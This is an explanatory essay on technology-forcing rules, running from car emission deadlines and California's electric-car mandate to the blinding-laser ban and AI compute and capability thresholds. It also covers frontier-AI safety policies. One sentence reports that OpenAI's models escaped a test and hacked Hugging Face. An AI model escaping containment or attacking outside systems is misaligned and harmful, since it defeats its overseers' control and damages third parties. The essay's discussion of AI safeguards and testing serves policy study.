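Congress also included what one senator called an "escape hatch". The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could postpone a deadline once, for one year. He first had to find that the delay was essential to the public interest, that the companies had tried in good faith to meet the deadline, and that they had shown the technology was not available. The National Academy of Sciences also had to be studying the question, and its findings could not indicate that the technology was available.

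### Prediction and prophecy

By 1972 the leading candidate was the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust pipe containing small amounts of metals such as platinum. On the metal's surface, hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide react with oxygen to form water and carbon dioxide. Lead ruins the metal, so the EPA also had to make oil companies sell unleaded petrol.

Five manufacturers applied for the one-year delay that spring. Carmakers and their suppliers had tested 500 cars. Only one had met the 1975 limits, and none had driven the 50,000 miles for which the law required a car to stay clean. William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first administrator, refused the delay anyway. His staff had predicted that the cars would pass, using this formula:

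emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

The answer depended heavily on the last term. For Ford's hydrocarbons the EPA used a factor of 0.80, which meant that the car would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences had used 2.5. A car emitting 0.3 grams at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles under the EPA's factor, well within the limit of 0.41, but 0.75 grams under the Academy's. For General Motors, which had done little testing of the best kind of catalyst, the EPA calculated how a car without a converter would perform with one tested mainly on Fords.

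The manufacturers sued, and in February 1973 the court sent the decision back to the EPA. The judges agreed that the agency could count on future improvements, but told it to distinguish "between prediction and prophecy" and to show that its method was reliable.

The court also compared the harm of wrongly keeping the deadline with the harm of wrongly delaying it. An EPA official had argued for keeping it because the agency could later relax a deadline that proved impossible, but could hardly reverse a delay that proved unnecessary. The court answered that relaxing the deadline late would penalize whichever company had done best. Ford seemed to be ahead, and would have spent heavily on cars that cost more and drove worse, and the EPA would then loosen the limit to whatever its slowest rival could meet. A year's delay would add little pollution, because the 1974 limits were already far below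 the emissions of uncontrolled cars. Keeping the deadline might even increase pollution if buyers disliked the 1975 models and kept their old cars.

In April Ruckelshaus granted the delay and set interim limits. California's limits were strict enough to require converters on every new car sold there, about a tenth of the national total. He expected most models elsewhere to meet their limits without converters, which would give manufacturers a year to learn to mass-produce the devices while making relatively few. But according to the National Research Council, more than 80 percent of new American cars had converters in 1975, up from none in 1974. Manufacturers had their own reasons to switch, because the engine adjustments they had relied on until then had hurt fuel economy and performance.

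### How late the targets were

In 1977 Congress postponed the deadlines again, to 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides. It also loosened the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 grams to 1.0, and the federal limit did not come down to 0.4 until the 1994 models. The original targets therefore took effect five years late for hydrocarbons, six for carbon monoxide and 18 for nitrogen oxides.

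Nitrogen oxides were harder to remove because a converter has to take oxygen away from them while adding it to the other two pollutants. A three-way catalyst can do both, but only if the engine burns very close to 14.7 parts of air to one of fuel by weight. Keeping to that ratio required an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and a computer to adjust the fuel continuously. In 1981, 69 percent of new cars had these systems.

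The industry's forecast was much further off. Lee Iacocca, then a Ford executive, warned that the 90 percent requirement "could prevent continued production of automobiles". The EPA later put the cost of the equipment at about $750 a car. New cars are now about 99 percent cleaner than those of 1970, according to Resilience's *How California’s war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026), and lead levels in Los Angeles air have fallen about 50-fold since the 1970s, partly because converters needed unleaded petrol.

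Europe's experience suggests roughly what would have happened without the Act. Governments there required new emission controls only after they had succeeded in the United States, and most new petrol cars in the European Community did not need a converter until about 1993. Because Europe could copy finished American technology, a world without the Act might have waited even longer. Pressure from California alone might have made manufacturers act sooner, but they seem unlikely to have fitted converters to most American cars by 1975.

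### Did the standards cause the inventions?

Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, tested this with 2,098 American patents on car emission control that companies had applied for between 1970 and 1998. They measured the strictness of the rules by the estimated cost of the equipment needed to comply. In simplified form, their model was:

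expected patents = exp(b × earlier compliance cost + other factors)

They estimated a separate b for each of seven periods and included the total number of car patents among the other factors. A positive b means that companies patented more when compliance had recently become more expensive. The estimate was positive and statistically significant for 1970–73 and 1990–93, the years around the two most demanding laws, and was larger in the first period. It was slightly negative for 1978–81, just after Congress had granted its long delay. American firms also pulled ahead of foreign ones in patenting, but only in the early 1970s.

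The same researchers got a weaker result from a different model. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, estimated a single coefficient for the whole period and found no significant link between compliance cost and emissions patents. They attribute this to the 1980s, when there were no new standards, because averaging over all years would hide the effect. Their explanation is plausible, and patenting did rise around both laws. But the data contain only two bursts of regulation and almost nothing from before the first, so other events in those years could explain some of the increase.

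Airbags are a useful comparison because the same companies faced a similar order at the same time. In 1970 federal safety officials required new cars to protect front-seat occupants automatically by July 1973, and expected manufacturers to use airbags. General Motors sold some from 1974 but then gave up, and airbags did not become common until the late 1980s. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, argue that how officials carry out a technology-forcing rule strongly affects its result. They had pointed out in earlier work that the safety agency could postpone its own deadlines, while the EPA had to rely on Congress. Lee and colleagues object that this treats the technology as a "black box" and ignores how hard each system was to develop. Both explanations may be right, but the limits on postponing the EPA's deadlines probably helped keep carmakers working on converters.

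### California's bet on batteries

In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, ordered the seven largest carmakers to offer cars with no exhaust emissions. These had to make up 2 percent of each company's sales in the state in 1998, 5 percent in 2001 and 10 percent in 2003, with a fine of $5,000 for each car a company fell short. The rule did not require a particular technology, but only battery cars could realistically comply.

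*The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate* (Collantes and Sperling, 2008) reconstructs the decision from hearing records and about 50 interviews. Board staff had recently concluded that battery cars had little promise. Then in January 1990 General Motors unveiled the Impact, an electric two-seater that the company said could go 124 miles on a charge. Staff members drove one and were impressed. They estimated that an electric car would cost $1,350 more than a petrol one, or $3,500 at most, and assumed that cheaper maintenance would pay for replacement batteries. They did not study how many people would buy one.

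The staff knew that the lead-acid batteries of the day were inadequate. The batteries stored about 35 watt-hours per kilogram, compared with 2,000 for petrol. The staff forecast that the electronics industry and the mandate itself would lead to much better batteries by 1998. One board member, Andrew Wortman, warned that owners would have to spend three or four thousand dollars on new batteries every 15 months. He moved to remove the mandate, but nobody seconded the motion.

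The rules called for a review every two years, and in 1995 the board asked four battery experts whether the technology would be ready. They concluded that only improved lead-acid and nickel-cadmium batteries would be available in 1998, and that nickel-metal-hydride and lithium-ion batteries might reach commercial production in 2000 or 2001 if nothing went wrong. In March 1996 the board cancelled the quotas for 1998 to 2002 and kept the 10 percent requirement for 2003. In return, the carmakers agreed to sell cleaner petrol cars nationwide and to test advanced batteries with customers.

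The California Air Resources Board's *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking* says the mandate led to significant advances but acknowledges that the 1990 timetable was wrong. The board feared that disappointing cars would put buyers off and set the programme back by far more than five years. Even the experts' revised dates were optimistic for lithium-ion batteries, which first powered a regular-production electric car, Tesla's Roadster, in 2008.

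Carmakers fought the 2003 requirement in court, and California dropped it that year, as Trailer Life's *California Electric-Vehicle Rule Dropped* reported. Carmakers could then comply mainly by producing hybrids, very clean petrol cars and a few fuel-cell vehicles. General Motors took back the roughly 1,100 production versions of the Impact it had leased and destroyed most of them.

### Did the mandate bring electric cars sooner?

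In 2007 the mandate seemed to have failed by its own standards. The Public Policy Institute of California (2007) concluded that it had done little to make batteries cheaper or better. Bedsworth and Taylor (2007), whose study was the basis for that conclusion, did credit the programme with putting thousands of extremely clean cars on the road, but not in the way its creators had intended.

Later evidence is more favorable. *Exploring car manufacturers' responses to technology-forcing regulation* (Wesseling, Farla and Hekkert, 2015) followed carmakers' patents, sales and lobbying from 1990 to 2013 and found that they moved over time from resisting the mandate towards innovating. *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies* (Rozendaal and Vollebergh) used company patents from 2000 to 2016 to study fuel-economy and greenhouse gas standards, and found that stricter standards consistently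 led to more patents on electric and hydrogen cars. That finding supports technology-forcing in general but is not direct evidence about California's quotas.

The most concrete link is the money Tesla earned under the 1990 rules, which let a company that sold more zero-emission cars than required sell credits to one that fell short. Tesla reported its first quarterly profit, of $11 million, in the first quarter of 2013, but it would have made a loss without the roughly $68 million it earned from these credits.

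But the batteries in those cars came from consumer electronics. Sony began selling lithium-ion cells for portable devices in 1991, and mass production, increasingly in China, later cut their price by about 90 percent. Electric cars would almost certainly have arrived without California's mandate. It probably brought them forward by some years, though no study isolates its effect well enough to say how many. Plug-in cars, including hybrids, passed 10 percent of the state's new car sales in 2021, 18 years after the original deadline.

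California has since tried again with much better batteries. In 2022 it required 35 percent of 2026 models to be zero-emission or plug-in hybrid, rising to 100 percent in 2035. The state needs a federal waiver to set its own car standards, and in June 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked the waiver for this rule. California sued. The EPA then sought to have Congress repeal four more waivers, for cars, trucks and garden equipment. On September 2, 2026, a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction blocking that attempt (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). The law Congress was using lets it cancel an agency's rules but generally not its orders, and the EPA had relabelled the waivers as rules (Mindock, 2026, *A federal judge just suggested that EPA’s Zeldin may have misled Congress*). Shepardson reports that California could lose its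 power over exhaust emissions indefinitely if the administration eventually wins.

### Banning a weapon before armies adopted it

In October 1995, governments meeting in Vienna agreed to ban blinding laser weapons, in a protocol to the UN convention on inhumane conventional weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross had campaigned for the ban because it expected portable lasers to become cheap enough for any army or armed group to blind soldiers in large numbers, silently and from a long distance.

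The weapons were close to use. China was advertising the ZM-87, a tripod-mounted laser that could injure eyes at two or three kilometres. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that was meant to attack enemy sights and other optics but could also blind the person looking through them.

The ban is narrow. It covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness in people using the naked eye or ordinary glasses, whether as their only combat function or one of several. The loss of sight must be incurable and leave the person with vision worse than 20/200, meaning they can't see from 20 feet what most people can see from 200. States may not use these weapons or transfer them to anyone, but the protocol does not forbid developing or making them. Rangefinders, target markers, lasers that dazzle temporarily and lasers aimed at equipment remain legal, even if they sometimes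 blind people by accident.

Armed forces could accept the ban on blinding laser weapons because it still allowed the lasers they already depended on. Their own soldiers were also vulnerable to these weapons, since goggles block only the wavelengths their designers anticipate. Smoke and fog weaken a laser, and a soldier who can aim one at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead. The weapons programmes were small, so few officers or companies had much to lose from a ban.

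More than 100 countries have joined the protocol, including China, Russia and the United States. No state is confirmed to have used a purpose-built blinding laser in battle since 1995. This is limited evidence of compliance, because the protocol has no inspectors and an investigator can rarely establish what a laser's designers intended. In 2018, for example, the United States said that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured two American airmen, which China denied.

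The forecast was right about the technology. Anyone can now buy a hand-held laser that can damage eyesight. Armies have not blinded soldiers in large numbers, but that might have been true without the protocol. The military drawbacks of these weapons suggest that governments gave up something they hardly wanted.

The American programme suggests that the ban still had some effect. The United States had resisted a ban until 1995, and the Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted laser in the same month as the Vienna agreement. Because that weapon targeted optics, its supporters could have argued that the narrow definition allowed it. Without the campaign and the negotiations, the US Army would probably have bought at least a few, and other armies might have followed.

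## How well have training-compute thresholds for AI held up?

The Clean Air Act limited cars' exhaust emissions, which were close to the thing that harmed people. Lawmakers who wanted rules for frontier AI had no comparable way to measure danger, so between 2023 and 2025 most of them used training compute as a proxy, much as the old computer export rules used the MTOPS rating. Training compute is an input, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

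By late 2026, some of the most capable models were below the thresholds. This was a more serious problem than the one many people had expected, which was that too many models would cross them.

### Why lawmakers counted operations

A developer can work out the figure before training begins. For most language models a good approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about four more, which gives the factor of 6. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so training it took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

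Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give several other reasons for basing thresholds on compute. Training costs rise with compute, so a high threshold spares small companies. The cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without learning how the model works. A developer who uses less compute to avoid the rule will generally end up with a weaker model. An Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations a week, so reaching 10^26 would take about 10,000 of them running for a year, which few companies could afford in 2023.

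The link between compute and ability is based on scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors in predicting text fall fairly smoothly as training compute grows. Models that make fewer of these errors also tend to do better at other tasks, including dangerous ones.

A compute threshold therefore contains a hazard forecast that the first models able to help cause large-scale harm will be those trained with more than a certain amount of compute. It also assumes that this amount will stay roughly the same and that only a few rich companies will be able to reach it.

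The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and the United States set its at 10^26. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the best model of the day, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The European threshold was about half that figure, and the American one was about five times it. Training compute was doubling about every six months, and a fivefold increase takes 2.3 doublings, so at that rate the first model would have crossed 10^26 about 14 months after GPT-4, in May 2024. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a projection by a research group that tracks AI models, identifies the first as Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, nine months later than the doubling rate implied.

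### What each threshold triggers

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties above it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26 | Tell the government about the training run, the model's security and the results of safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, keep the model secure | In force |
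| US AI Diffusion rule (January 2025) | 10^26 | Get a licence to export the model's parameters | Rescinded May 2025 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Publish a report on each new model; the largest companies must also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | Due to take effect January 2027 |

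The executive order treated 10^26 as a temporary figure and told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions and update them regularly. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, about a month before the release of Grok 3, the first model that outsiders believed to be above the threshold.

The AI Diffusion rule, an export control, exempted models whose parameters had already been published and unpublished models weaker than the best published one. In effect, its threshold took account of what was already publicly available. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule.

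The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. A company can try to rebut this presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a secondary rule that leaves the statute alone, but it has apparently not done so. Its July 2025 guidelines kept the threshold and explained which compute counts towards it. In November 2025 it proposed amendments to the AI Act, mainly to delay other duties, and the resulting regulation of July 2026 seems to have left the threshold unchanged.

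In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which used a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations, objecting that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold but imposes lighter duties. According to the National Law Review, it covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold. The heaviest duties fall on developers whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

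The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained in September 2025 that the law only requires developers to say whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, which it described as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law does not specify how safe a model must be. Large developers must also report serious incidents and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*.

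New York's legislature passed a broader bill in June 2025, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's. Illinois has since enacted a frontier law too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Mistakes in the threshold also do less harm under transparency rules. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to write some unnecessary reports.

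### How many models were expected to cross

A threshold meant for a handful of models becomes hard to administer if hundreds cross it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, tried to predict when that would happen. They projected the computing power that companies would use to train AI each year to 2028, divided each year's total among models of different sizes based on the pattern of earlier years, and counted the models above each threshold.

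As of April 2025, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the European threshold, and two with more than 10^26, the American one. Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed the American one. The first count would have to grow by 40 to 88 percent a year, and the second would have to double every seven to ten months.

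Epoch AI made a projection a month later by a similar method. It assumed that the largest training run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year, which would require a $200 billion computing cluster by 2030. Its median forecast was about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A constant annual growth rate between those dates would give about 106 at the start of 2029, well inside Kumar and Manning's range. Epoch's estimates for 2027 varied widely, though, from about 10 models in its cautious scenario to 80 in its aggressive one.

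The definition of a model greatly affects these counts. Epoch counts each large training run once, however many products a company makes from it. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model, for example, because the Chinese company DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. A regulator who counted every variant separately would get a larger total.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether the forecasts are accurate, because most leading companies no longer publish their training compute. Epoch and others must estimate it from clues such as the size of a company's data centres. In December 2026 one company revealed that such estimates had been misleading.

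### Capable models below the line

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is one of the companies these laws were written for. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

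The figure apparently includes the later stages of training as well as the first. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the company clarified this after publication. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10^26, since Kaplan wrote only about most of them.

If even one Claude model has passed California's training-compute threshold, Anthropic remains a large frontier developer under the state's law. But many of the law's duties apply only to individual models above the threshold. California does not require a transparency report for a new Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, even if it is the most capable model in the world. Anthropic publishes long safety reports anyway, but the threshold was supposed to make such reports compulsory. The EU's lower threshold probably still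 covers most of these models.

Kaplan's explanation is that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capability. Better training data, model designs and training methods keep reducing the number of operations needed to get the same result. In the essay *My picture of the present in AI*, an AI researcher guesses that algorithms account for 60 to 80 percent of overall progress.

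Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the pace. Most AI tests become too easy within a few years, so the researchers used models that had taken several tests to put all the tests and models on one scale. They could then compare how much compute models of equal ability had needed in different years. The amount fell about sixfold a year. If C₀ is the compute a given ability takes today and g is the yearly gain in efficiency, then after t years it takes

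C = C₀ / g^t

For an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP at the start, the result depends on g as follows:

| Years later | Sixfold yearly gain | Threefold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

At the sixfold rate, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP when President Biden signed his order in October 2023 would take about 4.6 × 10^23 in October 2026. The hardware needed would fall from 10,000 A100 chips running for a year to 47. The compute required would drop below the EU threshold after about 15 months and be less than a twentieth of it by October 2026. Even if the true rate is only threefold, the compute required would fall below the EU threshold within three years.

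These figures are rough. Ho and colleagues measured performance on tests, which may improve faster than the abilities regulators worry about. Some efficiency gains may appear only in very large training runs. A small company would also need to know the more efficient methods, which leading companies try to keep secret. Discovering them takes experiments that use a lot of compute, which Kaplan still calls "perhaps the most important resource" in AI research. The compute used in these experiments doesn't count towards the threshold because it isn't used to train the finished model.

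The assumption that few companies can reach a dangerous level looks weaker too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably have less than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest belongs to companies with no interest in building frontier models, but almost any of them could obtain 47 chips.

### What the count leaves out

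When the EU was drafting the AI Act, 90 to 99 percent of training compute went into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind describe in a joint article how methods other than pre-training have since weakened the link between total compute and ability.

The most important is reinforcement learning, which gives a model problems to attempt and strengthens whatever led to good answers. Developers use it to teach models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 77 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have barely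 changed the score.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Reinforcement learning then raised the score of an experimental version, R1-Zero, from 10 percent to 71 percent on a difficult mathematics contest, using about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. The total was roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of the EU threshold. The finished model, R1, rivalled o1 on many tests when DeepSeek released it in January 2025.

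Both the EU and California count reinforcement learning towards a model's training compute, so companies can't leave it out. But a threshold still treats all operations as equal, though some add far more ability than others. This problem grows as companies do more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- or fivefold a year for pre-training. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before, a change that came around the time reasoning models became prominent.

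In distillation, a small "student" model is trained to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance and took 3 percent as much compute to train. If a company trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and a student with 10^25, the teacher is above California's threshold and the student is far below it, even though most of the student's abilities came from the teacher. New York's legislators had noticed this, and their original bill also covered cheaper models that cost at least $5 million to build, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

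Developers also use models to generate training data for other models. Generating this data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training it. The AI Act counts this compute but the American executive order did not, so the same model could have had a different official compute total under each.

Finally, a model can become more capable after training if users let it work on a problem for longer or connect it to tools for writing and running code. A regulator who looks only at training compute would miss these gains. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent may use during a test changes how difficult a task it can solve.

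### A first filter, or a false sense of precision

Heim and Koessler anticipated many of these objections. They call training compute a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for risk, and argue that it should serve only as a first filter. Under their proposal, a company whose model crosses the threshold would have to tell the government and test the model, and the test results would determine which precautions it had to take. They argue that most other AI rules should not depend on compute.

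That defence answers the complaint that some models above the threshold are harmless, because the tests are meant to find that out. It helps much less with models below the threshold, because any dangerous model the filter misses is never tested. Heim and Koessler expected better algorithms to weaken the threshold gradually. With a sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, the compute needed for a given ability halves every four and a half months, which is faster than most legislatures can pass a bill.

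They also recommended counting only pre-training, partly because later training usually added about 1 percent to total compute, and at most about 14 percent in the cases they knew of. That was reasonable in 2024 but no longer is, because reinforcement learning has grown. Their practical argument has held up better, since a company still can't test a model's abilities before the model exists but can estimate its compute.

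In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Hooker predicted that the thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. Hooker pointed out that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than another number. Hooker also argued that the relationship between compute and risk was changing too quickly for any fixed threshold to work, and that researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at which scale.

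Part of Hooker's evidence was that small models often beat much larger ones. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion. Comparing parameter counts exaggerates the difference, because Llama was trained on about four times as much text. But by the formula above, Llama still used only about a fifth as much compute as Falcon (about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP versus 3.8 × 10^24).

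Hooker has turned out to be more right than Heim and Koessler on the central question of whether a fixed number would keep its meaning. Kaplan's disclosure is the clearest evidence, because it concerns the companies and models that lawmakers had in mind. Hooker's complaint that the laws did not specify what to count is now weaker, since California's statute and the Commission's guidelines both specify it in some detail. It is also too early to say that the thresholds have failed to reduce risk. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe it as mainly a way to collect evidence for later rules.

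### Raise the number or lower it?

Officials who controlled computer exports only ever had to raise their limit. For AI, there are good reasons to raise the compute threshold and good reasons to lower it, and Heim and Koessler acknowledged that it was not obvious which direction was right.

To cover only the largest training runs, a government has to raise its compute threshold as those runs grow. At fourfold growth a year, a threshold of 10^26 in October 2023 would have become 6.4 × 10^27 three years later. If the government instead wants to catch every model with a given level of ability, it has to lower the threshold, which at Ho and colleagues' rate would have fallen to 4.6 × 10^23 over the same period. The two thresholds differ by a factor of nearly 14,000.

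Raising the threshold over time keeps regulators' workload manageable. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. Hooker proposed a similar threshold that would adjust automatically to cover a fixed percentage of each year's models. Both would exempt models as capable as ones the government recently thought worth watching. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, a model trained with as much compute as today's largest will be exempt from Kumar and Manning's threshold in about 18 months, whether or not anyone has shown it to be safe. Under Hooker's version, a developer might also not know whether the rule applied until other companies had released their models.

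Lowering the threshold would restore its original meaning but cover far more developers. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and it considered fewer than half of them notable. Requiring full safety testing of every such model would heavily burden universities and small companies, and most of the resulting reports would be of little interest. A lower threshold makes more sense for a very light duty, such as telling a regulator that the model exists.

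The EU already lets the Commission consider test results, the quality and size of the training data, and the number of users when deciding whether to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP. These criteria could have caught a model like R1, but they require officials to notice the model and make a case, while the compute threshold obliges the company to come forward. Hooker's proposed index of several risk measures could also catch such models, but it would have the same difficulty, because someone has to do the measuring.

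Regulating by company size avoids counting operations. California still relies on a compute threshold, and its revenue test only narrows the group that the threshold selects. The Assembly committee added the revenue test in July 2025, at $100 million, to avoid overburdening start-ups, and the legislature later raised it to $500 million. According to the Reason Foundation, a Michigan bill has no compute threshold and covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. That would cover Anthropic's efficient models as well as its largest. Spending is also a better test than revenue, since a well-funded start-up can train a powerful model before it has any customers.

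A spending test would still miss a small company that copied a frontier model cheaply. In the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), California's legislators warn that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. But for now, the companies that spend the most are usually the first to reach a new level of ability, so combining a spending test with the existing compute threshold looks like the best fix. It would cover the most capable models without also covering hundreds of small developers.

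California is likely to be the next place to consider a change. The California Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, and its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, four weeks after Kaplan's disclosure. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that the review was a response to "scope creep", the danger that a growing number of developers would cross the threshold. The department will now have to consider the opposite problem. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires it to take account of international and federal thresholds, and to aim for definitions that a developer can apply before training and an outsider can verify. Those requirements favour thresholds based on compute or spending over any that depend on testing the finished model.

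The department can only advise, because legislators removed an earlier provision that would have let officials update the definitions by regulation. But political pressure for a new law exists. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, after its models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposed baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development and a power to order emergency shutdowns. These duties would cost companies much more than publishing a report, so a badly placed threshold would do more harm than it does now.

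## Do thresholds based on what an AI model can do avoid the problem?

A capability threshold applies to a model because of what it can do, even if it took little compute to train. This avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds. The leading AI companies already use capability thresholds in their safety policies. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research group GovAI, describes those policies as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. But someone still has to decide in advance which abilities matter, how to test for them and what precautions to prepare, and each decision involves a prediction.

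### How the companies' thresholds work

A company describes an ability it considers dangerous, tests its new models for that ability, and applies stronger safeguards to any model that has it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives an example test for biological weapons. Novices attempt simulated versions of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare how often each group succeeds.

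Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic then filters what users ask and what the model answers, pays outsiders to look for ways around the filters, and tightens security against theft of the model. A model reaches the higher threshold if it could replace a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred, on a well-funded team developing a new kind of weapon capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

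OpenAI defines two capability levels for each kind of risk. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could create new ones. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model.

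Google DeepMind's framework, first published in May 2024, lists "critical capability levels". It also sets an alert threshold, a test score suggesting that a model could reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

### Where the forecasts remain

Choosing which abilities should count requires a forecast of which ones will be dangerous. Anthropic's higher biology threshold is based on the assumption that scarce expertise is the main thing preventing a well-funded group from developing a new weapon. If the main obstacle is something else, such as getting materials or testing the weapon in secret, a model could cross the threshold without adding much danger. The threshold also relies on a comparison with a hypothetical world in which the group has only the best AI models of 2023.

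The definition of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a forecast. One way to reach the threshold is for AI progress to run at twice the rate the company would have expected without much help from AI. Nobody can observe that rate, so the company has to estimate it from past trends.

Safety margins need a forecast as well, because a model under development keeps improving between tests. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, tracked this improvement by "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods. The company was to repeat its tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and to design them to give warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the danger level. Like a fixed limit, such a margin lasts for less time when the technology improves faster. The current policy illustrates normal progress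 with a threefold yearly growth in compute and a threefold gain in efficiency, which together make effective compute grow ninefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold margin lasts almost ten months. If progress doubles in speed, so that each year brings two years' worth, effective compute grows 81-fold a year and the margin lasts less than five months.

A margin of this kind also depends on dangerous abilities growing predictably with effective compute. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one field to provide the sixfold margin, because it could not predict the margin confidently with its techniques, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work, so a five-month margin would run out before the next test.

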